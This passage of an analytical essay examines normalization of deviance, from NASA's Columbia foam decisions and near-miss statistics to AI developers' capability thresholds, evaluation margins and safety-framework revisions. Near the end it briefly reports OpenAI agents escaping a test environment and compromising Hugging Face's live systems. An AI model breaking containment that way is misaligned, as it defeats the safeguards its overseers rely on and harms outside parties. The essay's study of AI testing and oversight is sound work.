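The headquarters safety office added an estimate of a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area. Its analysts had counted only flights after the 1992 loss they knew of, which left out three earlier cases. They had also treated the two ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one do so. Before Columbia's last flight, 71 missions had usable pictures of the left ramp. The four losses NASA knew of in 2002 were more than 5 percent of those missions, and the six that had actually occurred were more than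 8 percent.

Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, challenged the argument and asked for a hazard assessment. In response, the reviewers acknowledged a threat by changing the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". But they approved STS-113 without changing the tank, and engineers did not update the hazard report. The shuttle launched at night, so nobody knows whether it lost foam too.

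### Columbia's last flight

The photo analysts spotted the strike on Columbia the day after launch. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the climb, and no camera showed exactly where it had hit. Bob Page, who led the group, asked the launch manager Wayne Hale to seek military pictures of the wing in orbit. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager asked about getting such pictures for his engineers. That afternoon, Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team analyzing the strike, asked his superiors, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

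The next morning, Hale got the military to start planning for the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for them. They said no. She did not ask Rocha's team, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. About an hour later, Ham asked by email whether foam was too light to endanger the orbiter. Lambert Austin, the head of systems integration, replied "NO" that afternoon and listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas, but managers still did not ask for pictures.

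Rocha's team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request. Its members heard that managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". Most of the team could not define that term when investigators asked. They wanted pictures to estimate the damage, but they had to show that the damage was serious before they could get them. The Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers had described after Challenger.

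Without pictures, the team relied on a model called Crater. It uses the size, density and speed of debris and the strength and density of a tile to predict how deeply the debris will penetrate the tile. Engineers had checked it against tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The piece that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger. The analyst had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about using it here.

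Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this, partly because Crater did not account for the tile's denser lower layer and had overestimated damage in tests with small debris. But a model that overestimates damage from small debris may not overestimate damage from a piece 400 times larger. If engineers could always attribute an alarming result to overestimation, hardly any result could have served as a warning.

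For the carbon panels, the team used a similar method based on tests with ice. It predicted penetration if debris struck at more than 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios, foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the panel would hold. They did no further analysis of the panels.

On 24 January, the team told Don McCormack, a manager in the engineering support room, that great uncertainties remained but that the analysis did not show a threat to the flight. McCormack summarized this for Ham's team without the engineers' charts. Ham asked whether the damage would be "a turnaround issue only", and McCormack said it would. The official minutes left out the discussion.

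The engineers had not given managers a clear warning. Rocha had drafted an email calling the refusal of pictures "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it. On 26 January, he reported that the last part of the analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue. Most of the engineers agreed, although they still wanted pictures. Ham had reportedly said that nothing could be done even if pictures showed damage. NASA later studied that question for the Board and judged that a rescue by Atlantis would have been "challenging but feasible" if managers had established the damage before the seventh day.

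### What Columbia adds to Challenger

In its chapter comparing the two accidents, the Board concludes that decisions about O-rings and foam followed "identical trajectories". This is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it may appear, because she largely wrote that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume. The Board's record of the foam decisions is better evidence. It shows that managers accepted a breach of the design rule and then cited that acceptance to justify the next flight.

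NASA repeated the pattern even after studying the Challenger accident. During the Challenger inquiry, the shuttle program manager cited the handling of foam strikes as an example of good risk management. Vaughan recounts that the agency then replaced managers, built systems to track recurring problems and opened every level of readiness review to engineers. But safety offices were still funded by the activities they oversaw, and later budget decisions undid other improvements. NASA had also introduced the labels "in-family" and "out-of-family" after Challenger to draw attention to serious problems, but managers came to use "in-family" to give less attention to familiar ones, including foam strikes.

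No one could calculate a safety margin for foam, as a critic could for the O-rings, because NASA had never tested what a piece of bipod ramp would do to the front edge of a wing. The hazard was also not clearly growing. The Board found that foam shedding had stayed roughly constant over the shuttle's lifetime, and the ramp piece lost in June 1992 covered more than four times the area of the one lost in October 2002. The worsening damage described in the comparison chapter therefore fits the O-rings better than the foam. NASA loosened its standard for foam mainly by changing labels and deadlines.

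Booster engineers wrote increasingly worried memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but the Board found nothing similar for foam. Serious disagreement over foam began only once Columbia was in orbit. Tile damage had seemed normal from the start because NASA had budgeted for replacing tiles before the shuttle first flew. Foam in the years before the Columbia accident is therefore a clearer case of shared acceptance than the O-rings.

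Columbia was already in orbit, but managers could still have checked it for damage. The military had begun planning to photograph the shuttle when NASA told them to stop. On the eve of Challenger's launch, by contrast, there was no time to run the missing cold-weather tests.

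## What surviving a near miss proves, and what people take it to prove

Before both shuttle accidents, managers cited a long run of safe flights as a reason to keep flying. Those flights were some evidence of safety, since a shuttle that failed on half its launches would almost certainly not have flown 24 times without a loss. But they supported only a modest conclusion about the next flight, and experiments suggest that people tend to draw a stronger one.

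### What 24 safe flights could show

Suppose that every shuttle launch before the Challenger disaster had the same unknown probability of disaster, p, and that the launches were independent. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^24. This equals 5 percent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7 percent, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The flights were good evidence that the shuttle's failure rate was below that, but they could not reliably distinguish a rate of 5 percent from one of 0.005 percent.

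The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of failure from such a record. If every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely at the start, the probability that the next trial fails is the number of failures so far plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. After 24 flights and no failures, that is 1 in 26, or about 3.8 percent. The starting assumption is too pessimistic for a spacecraft, because nobody would have launched one they thought had a 50 percent chance of exploding. But a much lower estimate had to come from engineering knowledge, because the flights alone could not support it.

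Feynman reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Both figures fit the record before Challenger. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent at 1 in 100, and almost 100 percent at 1 in 100,000. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible should therefore have moved only slightly toward management's, from 50 percent to about 56. NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100. To show the same for 1 in 100,000, it would have needed about 300,000 flights, or 820 years of daily launches. When the program ended, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

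*An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, by a National Academies committee that reviewed NASA's methods after the Challenger accident, put the long-run rate of catastrophic failure at 1 in 50 for a solid rocket motor of mature design, or 1 in 25 for a pair. If the shuttle's boosters had failed at that rate, NASA would still have had a 38 percent chance of flying 24 times without such a failure. The boosters may well have been more reliable, but 24 successful flights were too few to establish it.

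Counting parts instead of flights makes a record look longer. A NASA exhibit from the Challenger inquiry lists 171 field joints, six with some erosion of the primary O-ring and two with soot behind it, and adds that in all of them the ring "sealed effectively even with erosion". 171 successful joints sound much more convincing than 24 successful flights, but every launch used six field joints, and the failure of any one could destroy the shuttle. The 95 percent upper bound on the chance that at least one of the six fails is still about 10 percent.

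### When the next launch is different

All of these calculations assume that the next launch is like the earlier ones. That assumption was the weak point in NASA's reasoning, and Feynman had it in mind when he compared the agency's confidence to Russian roulette. He argued that surviving a danger before does not guarantee surviving it again unless people completely understand it, and NASA did not understand why the erosion varied from flight to flight. Still, a Russian roulette player who does not know how many bullets are in the gun learns a little from each empty click, as long as nobody adds a bullet between turns.

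When Challenger launched, its joints were at an estimated 31°F, and no shuttle had launched with its joints below 53°F before. Yet a manager responsible for the boosters said the conclusion before the launch was that there was "no significant difference in risk from previous launches", as quoted by Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*.

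Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published the best-known statistical analysis of the Challenger data in 1989. In its introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, a teaching note for statistics students, they explain why participants in the call on the eve of the launch saw no effect of temperature. A plot of only the damaged flights formed a rough U, with damage at both the cold and the warm end. People had left out the undamaged flights because they thought these carried no information.

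The warm end of the U depended heavily on one flight, 61-A, which had two damaged rings at 75°F. Cherry asks whether people would have read the plot correctly if only one of those rings had been damaged. Simonoff (1999) adds that this flight differed from the others because gas had blown past its rings without eroding them.

Dalal and his colleagues fitted a logistic regression to data from all 23 flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. In this standard model, the probability of damage rises or falls smoothly with temperature. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect and estimated at least a 13 percent probability of catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F. They estimated that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent. Their estimate for the cold launch is higher than the 11.7 percent upper bound from the flight record, but the two do not conflict, because the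 bound applies to launches like the first 24 and this launch was colder.

The 13 percent figure is uncertain. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls the step from flights at 53 to 81°F to a launch at 31°F an "enormous extrapolation". The committee whose report the National Academies published extrapolated the same way with a similar model. For the leak-check pressure NASA was using by 1986, the committee's model puts the log-odds of erosion in any one field joint at 8.3 − 0.17t, where t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The probability of erosion is then about 1 percent at 75°F, 33 percent at 53°F and 95 percent at 31°F, but the 90 percent confidence interval at 31°F runs from 50 to 100 percent.

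Erosion alone would not have destroyed the shuttle, so the committee followed the accident step by step, using both field and nozzle joints for the later steps. Gas had blown past 7 of the 24 primary rings that eroded, and in two of those cases it had also damaged the secondary ring. The committee had no usable rate for the last step, failure of the secondary ring, because only two secondary rings had been damaged and neither had failed. Two survivals out of two are consistent, at the 95 percent level, with any failure rate up to 78 percent.

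The committee left the failure rate of a damaged secondary ring as an unknown. Its formula gives about an 11 percent chance of losing the shuttle at 31°F if a damaged secondary ring fails one time in four, and a 39 percent chance if it always fails. The committee offered the exercise only to illustrate a method, but it shows how little the flight record could prove. NASA had 24 safe flights but only two observations of the part on which the shuttle's survival would depend.

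The foam record had the same weakness. By January 2003, the shuttle had flown more than a hundred times, and foam had come off on most of the flights for which NASA had pictures. But those pictures showed foam coming off the left bipod ramp on only six earlier missions, and only those six help us estimate how likely a piece of that ramp was to destroy an orbiter. The orbiter survived all six, which is consistent with any probability of destruction up to 39 percent. NASA knew of only four of these losses at the time, and four survivals are consistent with any probability up to 53 percent.

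A 13 percent risk also means that Challenger would probably have survived, as people usually do when they take a bad risk. If it had, reviewers could have cited the successful launch at 31°F as a precedent when someone next objected to the cold.

### How a near miss should change an estimate

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly through luck. It is bad news that the hazard appeared and good news that the system survived it. We can weigh the two by splitting the risk into the probability that the hazard appears and the probability that it then causes disaster.

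An invented spacecraft has flown ten times without any sign of a certain hazard. Laplace's rule puts the probability that the hazard appears on the next flight at 1 in 12. Nobody has seen what happens when it appears, so the same rule puts the probability of disaster if it does at 1 in 2. The overall risk is the product of the two, 4.2 percent. An eleventh flight with no sign of the hazard lowers this to 3.8 percent. But if the hazard appears on the eleventh flight and the craft survives, the two probabilities become 2 in 13 and 1 in 3, and the overall risk rises to 5.1 percent. The near miss should therefore make the engineers more worried.

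If the hazard also appears on each of the next nine flights and the craft survives them all, the estimate falls back to 4.2 percent, and further survivals lower it more. Engineers who relax a standard after many survivals are therefore not necessarily fooling themselves. Barkett and colleagues call treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety "a logically invalid inference." That is true if "evidence" means proof, but survival is still some evidence of safety. It is weaker evidence if the hazard is growing or if conditions differed each time, because the survivals are then no longer repeated trials of the same thing.

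### Four scores under a threshold

The same reasoning applies to a series of AI models that score just under a capability threshold. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 60 on a test, and four successive models score 48, 52, 55 and 58. Each time, the company determines that the model is below the threshold and releases it.

Suppose also that the test has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) of 3 points, about what 270 independent questions, each marked right or wrong, would give. A model's true score is what it would average over an endless supply of similar questions. If every true score seemed equally likely before the test (a "flat prior") and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that each model's true score is at or over the line is as follows.

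| Model | Measured score | Chance that the true score is 60 or more |
|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | 0.003% |
| Second | 52 | 0.4% |
| Third | 55 | 4.8% |
| Fourth | 58 | 25% |

If the errors are independent, there is about a 29 percent chance that at least one of the four models the company released is over the line, even though it applied its rule correctly each time. Nearly all of that risk comes from the last model.

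A straight line fitted to the four scores rises by 3.3 points per model and predicts a score of 61.5 for the next one. Four scores are limited evidence, but if ability does rise in a straight line, there is about a two-in-three chance that the next model's true score will be at least 60. A company that checks only whether each model is below 60 will miss this trend and be unprepared if the next model reaches 60.

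How high a model can score and still be released depends on who has the burden of proof. If the people who want to release a model must show with 95 percent confidence that it is below the threshold, the highest score that passes is about 55. If the people who object must show with the same confidence that it is above, the company can keep releasing models until one scores about 65. Between 55 and 65, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. The fourth model falls in that range. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers likewise had to prove that launching was unsafe, and could not.

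More testing could settle some of these cases. With nine times as many questions, the standard error would fall to 1 point, and the chance that a model scoring 58 is over the line would fall to about 2 percent. The company may also have other evidence that justifies a lower estimate than a flat prior gives, such as the judgment of experts who watched the model work. But extra questions do not correct an error that affects every answer. If weak elicitation lowers each score by 3 points, the fourth model's corrected score is 61, and with the original standard error of 3 points, the chance that it is over the line is 63 percent. Shared errors would also change the 29 percent figure. If chance moved all four scores by the same amount, the fourth model would be over the line whenever any of the others was, so the chance that at least one model is over the line would be 25 percent.

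In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modeled mathematically how testers miss an AI system's abilities. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and take the most severe danger detected as the estimate of what the system can do. This estimate is a lower bound, because the system may have abilities that no test brought out. The probability of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold depends on how far past it the system is and how sensitive the tests are over that range. If the sensitivity is a constant r and the system is d past the threshold, that probability is 1 − e^(−rd).

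If r is 0.2 per point, for example, testers have a 63 percent chance of catching a system 5 points over the line and an 86 percent chance of catching one 10 points over. They have no chance of catching one that has just reached it. Detection takes longer if nobody has built sensitive tests for the levels just above the threshold. Bova and colleagues attribute these gaps in testing partly to uncertainty about how AI abilities will develop and partly to competition between developers. Their model covers missed dangers but not false alarms, such as a high score from a system that saw the questions in training.

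An uneventful release is a different kind of evidence from a test score. If the models that scored 48, 52 and 55 caused no visible harm, the company has learned something about those models with the safeguards they had. It has learned more about common problems than NASA could from a flight, because a released model may serve millions of people and such problems will show up quickly. But a release tests a dangerous capability only if someone tries to use it, while every flight tested the boosters. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon may cause no harm for months because no capable and determined attacker has tried, and an attempt in progress may not be visible. The fourth model is also more capable than the first three, so their record is weaker evidence about it, as flights at 70°F were weak evidence about a launch at 31°F.

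### How people judge near misses

People do not usually do these calculations. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager similarly after a success and a near miss, but significantly differently after a failure. Dillon and Tinsley regard this as a missed chance to learn, because nobody holds the lucky manager to account.

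If luck separated the near miss from the failure, the two managers deserved similar ratings, and the difference in their ratings shows that participants judged by the outcome. The ratings alone do not show whether participants were too kind to the first manager or too harsh on the second.

In a second set of studies, the researchers tested whether information about near misses changes what people do next. Participants made day-to-day operating decisions for a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. In one experiment, according to screenshots Dillon and Tinsley published with the paper, everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

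That choice could be defended if the participants doubted the failure data, because a record of survivals would then give them some reason to lower their estimate, as in the spacecraft example. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this did not explain their results. People felt safer after near misses, but they had not necessarily lowered the probability they gave for failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from quick association and the probability from deliberate reasoning. If they are right, a group can record the correct risk in its documents and still become more relaxed about it, and a reviewer who checks only the stated probability would miss the change.

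Near misses can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People underestimate the danger and take more risk if they see the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions if they see it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for several hazards, including hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different amounts of experience.

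An explanation for PreventionWeb calls a near miss "resilient" if people think they can withstand the hazard, and "vulnerable" if they think they were lucky. A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city can be either, depending on how residents interpret it. The shuttle engineers argued over the same two interpretations. When hot gas damaged a secondary O-ring on 51-B, managers could say that the backup had worked, while Boisjoly feared that NASA would lose a flight if the same failure happened in a field joint.

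Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about earlier near misses can lower people's sense of risk and make them less likely to protect themselves. In a later hurricane experiment from the same line of research, people who knew of a harmless near miss were less likely to take protective measures than people who had no near-miss information or people who knew of a near miss with vivid bad consequences.

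These experiments are good evidence that near misses can change individual choices, but weaker evidence about organizations. The hurricane studies asked people how they would respond to imagined situations, and participants did not have colleagues who could object, months to investigate or a career at stake. A company's safety staff have all three, and they also face commercial pressure, so the effect could be smaller or larger in practice.

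Some evidence from NASA also supports the experimental findings. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Dillon, Tinsley and two co-authors tracked the anomalies NASA reported on shuttle missions before and after each accident. Early missions produced many more reports than the missions that led up to the accidents. Reports could have fallen because engineers were fixing the problems, but Dillon, Tinsley and their co-authors thought it more likely that people had stopped reporting familiar ones.

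### Evidence from other industries

If surviving a risk makes people accept it, the pattern should appear far beyond NASA. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for research on normalization of deviance or of risk in dangerous industries. They selected 33 of 147 papers, excluding those that discussed only the shuttle accidents. Fourteen of the 33 concerned healthcare, nine concerned energy, chemicals and other process industries, and the rest covered fields such as aviation, rail and firefighting.

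A review of papers on normalization of deviance sorted what they described into seven themes, including production pressure, leadership, culture and a lack of negative consequences. According to the review, when people depart from a procedure and no harm follows, they may conclude that the procedure was too cautious.

Some of the cases closely resemble a run of near-threshold results. Train drivers in one study met warning signals so often, on some journeys continuously, that the signals lost much of their effect. Experienced pilots reported getting used to bad weather and took more risks in it than less experienced pilots. New safety equipment could also make people feel safe enough to drop older precautions. But many other cases involve workers who skip a step to save time, such as clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitors before the anesthetic has worn off. A company that releases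 a model after completing every required test has not skipped a step in that sense.

The review provides only limited support for the general theory. Most of the 33 papers were conceptual or relied on accident reports and case studies. The reviewers count 21 papers that used secondary data and a "remaining 13", seven of them case studies, which makes 34 papers rather than 33. They did not grade the papers' quality, and they dropped 20 others because they could not get the full text. One person coded all the material, and nobody has tested the resulting model. The reviewers acknowledge most of these limits and call for experiments.

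The way they selected papers matters even more. They searched for work that already used the concept, and much of that work began with an accident and looked backward. Such a search is unlikely to find organizations that responded well to near misses, or those that relaxed an unnecessarily strict rule and suffered no harm. According to one of the papers, shortcuts rarely cause serious process-safety problems and often help a plant meet its targets. The review can therefore show how people in many industries describe the process, but not how often a run of near misses ends in disaster.

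Barkett and colleagues overstate what the review found. They write that it found consistent evidence, in every sector, of the four mechanisms they apply to AI companies: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. The first two correspond to themes in the review, but structural secrecy comes up only briefly, in a discussion of healthcare, and the erosion of independent oversight is not one of the seven themes. Even the normalization of risk, which is central to the reviewers' model, appeared in eight of the nine papers on process industries but only three of the 14 on healthcare.

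## What would count as deviance in AI testing

The deviance at NASA was damage that the shuttle's designers had said should not happen. An AI company whose model scores just below a capability threshold has no damaged part to inspect. To judge whether such companies have normalized deviance, we first need to know which parts of AI testing correspond to parts of the shuttle program, and how closely.

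### Matching the parts

| Shuttle program | AI developer |
|---|---|
| Design requirement, such as no hot gas on the O-rings | Capability threshold, such as meaningful help for a novice making a biological weapon |
| Anomaly, such as an eroded ring | Near-threshold result, such as a score just under the cutoff |
| Flight | Release |
| Flight rationale: the argument that it was safe to fly again | Capability determination: the judgment that a model is below the threshold |

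NASA's flight rationale most closely matches the capability determination in AI testing, because both require a committee to make a yes-or-no decision from uncertain technical evidence. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If no score crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The scores do not bind the group, because its finding also reflects "holistic judgment". NASA's reviewers had similar freedom, and they used it to accept damage that the design did not allow.

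Developers also apply old assessments to new versions of a model. Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. A later version needs another one only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI ordinarily adds no safety measures when it fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already judged to be below High, unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. These rules avoid pointless testing, but they also let developers use an old judgment to justify a new release, much as NASA later used its review before mission 41-C to justify accepting damage that the reviewers had never considered.

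### Where the comparison is weak

A capability threshold is a poor match for a design requirement, because a model that scores just under a threshold has violated nothing, while even shallow erosion violated the design of the booster joint. Google considers such a model an acceptable risk because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. Even a model that crosses a threshold may be fit for release if its safeguards are strong enough.

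Complying with the rules does not rule out normalization of deviance, since NASA's managers mostly complied too. In *System Effects*, Vaughan writes that following all the rules convinced NASA's staff that they had done everything possible to make a mission safe. But those rules governed how to make decisions, and managers followed them while the O-rings departed from what engineers had expected of the hardware. A company whose model scores 56 against a threshold of 60 may be meeting both its procedures and its technical standard. However, if its framework includes a margin in the rule, as Anthropic's once did, releasing a model with a close score and no added safeguards could itself be a breach.

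Developers also want capability to rise, whereas nobody at NASA wanted more erosion. The skill that helps a student fix a failed experiment may also help someone make a weapon, so companies expect scores on dangerous-capability tests to go up. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. If its next model scores close to a threshold, that result is what the company forecast.

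An anomaly in AI testing would have to be something the developer's own safety argument had ruled out. For example, a score might jump far beyond the forecast, or a released model might do something its test results suggested it could not. OpenAI's framework makes some allowance for such surprises by requiring testing for even a minor update if it brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

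Each new model is also a new system, so close results from successive models are not the same fault recurring. This is only a partial contrast with NASA, because Vaughan describes the shuttle as an experimental vehicle on which design changes and unpredictable flight conditions produced anomalies in many parts on every mission. AI companies also sometimes judge a series of models together. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Although the models change, the same company makes the same kind of decision about each of them, and normalization would appear in those decisions.

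An AI test normally exposes nobody to the hazard, but every shuttle flight exposed its crew. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan explains that engineers got no readings from the O-rings during a flight and had to wait for the vehicle to return. They could see damage only after the crew had run the risk. An AI developer can test a model before releasing it to the public, and a high score on a virology quiz hurts no one. A score just under the threshold is not a near miss, because nothing has almost gone wrong.

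This advantage is smaller for models that can act on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the breach as a sign of growing risk and says it made work on containment more urgent. An escape like this resembles O-ring erosion much more closely than a test score does, because a safeguard failed and engineers can examine how.

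The harm from a release may also be slow or hard to trace. After a flight, engineers could take a booster joint apart and measure the erosion to a thousandth of an inch. By contrast, someone planning an attack with a model's help might take years and use several models as well as textbooks, and investigators might never learn which of these was decisive. If a model speeds up AI research, the danger comes mainly from the systems the research produces later.

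A capability threshold also does not measure harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast it with a risk threshold, which states directly how much risk is too much and which they consider more principled. For example, a risk threshold might limit how much an AI system may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Two models with the same capability score can pose very different risks if one has better safeguards or many more users. So a model that scores closer to a capability threshold than its predecessor is not necessarily more dangerous to release.

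*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments have not agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable, and that industry labs and AI safety organizations have filled the gap with tolerances skewed by a supposed arms race. If so, the thresholds may have been too lenient from the start. That would be a serious failing, but a company that kept to those thresholds would not be normalizing deviance, because normalization of deviance is a departure from a group's own earlier standard.

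### Three ways a standard could drift

A score close to a dangerous-capability threshold is not deviance by itself, but a company could come to treat looser handling of close scores as normal. It could move the threshold, accept weaker evidence for ruling out a dangerous capability, or do nothing as the margin shrinks, for example when four successive models score 48, 52, 55 and 58 against a threshold of 60.

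If the company raises the threshold to 65 after the fourth model, it can treat a fifth model that scores 61 as safe, although the old rule would have required stronger safeguards. A company can get the same result by redefining the ability being tested or dropping a category of risk. Such changes matter if the old rule would have led to a different decision about a model the company wants to release.

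Developers can also change the rules around a threshold. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. In its next policy, it extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That is plausible, since the company had used the extra days to improve its methods. But a longer interval also gives models more time to improve between tests, so whether the change was safe depends on how fast they were improving.

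OpenAI made a larger change in 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Its new framework allowed it to release High models if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, so whether OpenAI lowered its standard depends largely on how good the safeguards are. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still working on that update when it found that a model might already have reached Critical. Announcing a revision in advance makes it less suspicious, but the company has a stronger incentive to choose a convenient threshold once it knows what its model can do.

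A company can also keep the threshold at 60 but require less evidence that a model is below it, a change that someone reading only the framework would not see. For example, it might require 95 percent confidence for the first three models, which all meet that standard, and then release the fourth because most of its staff think the model is safe.

This kind of drift is hard to avoid, because the best evidence that a model is below a threshold disappears as models improve. Anthropic once considered it enough, for its autonomous AI research threshold, to show that a model had not reached an easier checkpoint. That argument is strong, since a model that fails at easier work is very unlikely to manage harder work. But once models reach the checkpoint, the company needs another argument.

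Saturated tests create the same problem. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that manual testing by experts could still measure improvement when benchmarks no longer could, but was slower and cost more. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted that safety arguments based on a model's inability to cause harm would fail within a year.

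New kinds of evidence are sometimes stronger than old ones. For example, a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help is better evidence of weapons risk than a multiple-choice test. The concern is that a company will accept weaker evidence as its models become more capable, which is when it needs the strongest evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic called the assessments it used to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold "more subjective than we would like".

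Finally, the company may keep both the threshold and its standard of evidence but treat the score of 58 as it treated the score of 48. It has followed its rule about the threshold, but it may have broken a promise to act earlier. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination, and Google's alert thresholds are supposed to lead to a response plan. An outsider can look for a response, such as further testing, early safeguards or a public warning like the one OpenAI gave about cyber capabilities in August 2026.

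A response also has to be able to change the decision. NASA's launch constraint on the nozzle joint prompted reviews but never stopped a flight. An AI company could likewise order extra tests whenever a model scored just under a threshold, then release it regardless of the results.

A company may have good reasons for any of these changes. A threshold may have been badly worded, a new test may be better, and a narrow margin may be safe if the measurement is precise. The change is normalization of deviance if the company accepts it mainly because close results have become familiar and nothing bad has followed them.

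### The case that AI companies are already drifting

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers already show the conditions that preceded past disasters. They draw four mechanisms from research on organizational failure: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They illustrate these with Challenger and two other cases.

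Barkett and colleagues illustrate structural secrecy with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and operators misread contradictory instruments. Staff had long handled minor anomalies with informal workarounds that nobody systematically reported or analyzed. They illustrate the erosion of oversight with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had expanded the software's authority in stages and judged each change acceptable, and its own employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf. The three cases can show how the mechanisms work, but Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show how often those mechanisms lead to disaster.

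In AI, the production pressure comes from commercial competition and from rivalry between the United States and China. A test that might delay a release becomes an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has already shifted to those who urge caution, in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. Such a shift would matter a great deal for near-threshold results, because the burden of proof often decides their outcome. But three of the four works they cite for this claim date from 2014 to 2018, before any AI company had a safety framework. Those works can explain why companies might feel pressure to race, but not who bears the burden of proof when a company reviews a model today.

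Barkett and colleagues' evidence for false assurance is that developers treat good benchmark results and uneventful releases as signs of safety, although a model can pass a test and still behave badly in ways the test was not designed to detect. False assurance is the mechanism most relevant to a run of close scores. But their source for the claim that each uneventful release lowers the standard for the next is a 2021 report on the opportunities and risks of large general-purpose models, which is also older than the frameworks. They present the Hugging Face breach as proof that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The breach shows that containment failed, but not that past success had made OpenAI careless.

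As evidence of structural secrecy, they point out that safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, and they cite safety researchers who left their companies and publicly complained that products came first. These departures are better evidence of production pressure than of a hidden problem, because a researcher who resigns over a company's priorities has seen the problem and disagrees with management about it. Some of Thiokol's engineers likewise saw the problem and disagreed with management in the summer of 1985.

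There is a stronger case that oversight is weak. Companies write their own safety policies, run the evaluations and enforce the results, and most of the expertise needed to check their work develops in-house. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing certifying its own aircraft. But AI companies never had a strong independent regulator, so "erosion" is the wrong word. The paper calls AI governance "embryonic", and California and the European Union have recently added requirements.

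Barkett and colleagues also claim that mechanisms which appeared one at a time in the older disasters now appear together in AI, which would make the danger worse. Vaughan's work contradicts the claim about the older disasters, since she traced both shuttle accidents to several causes working together.

Barkett and colleagues say they cannot offer a "smoking gun", because the full evidence of normalization exists only after a disaster. The departures and repeated policy revisions would also be consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues propose to distinguish normalization from learning by checking whether revisions follow competitive events or new safety information. They acknowledge that AI safety researchers are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness is not enough if the organization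 stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. They also concede that they partly conflate companies and governments, which have different incentives.

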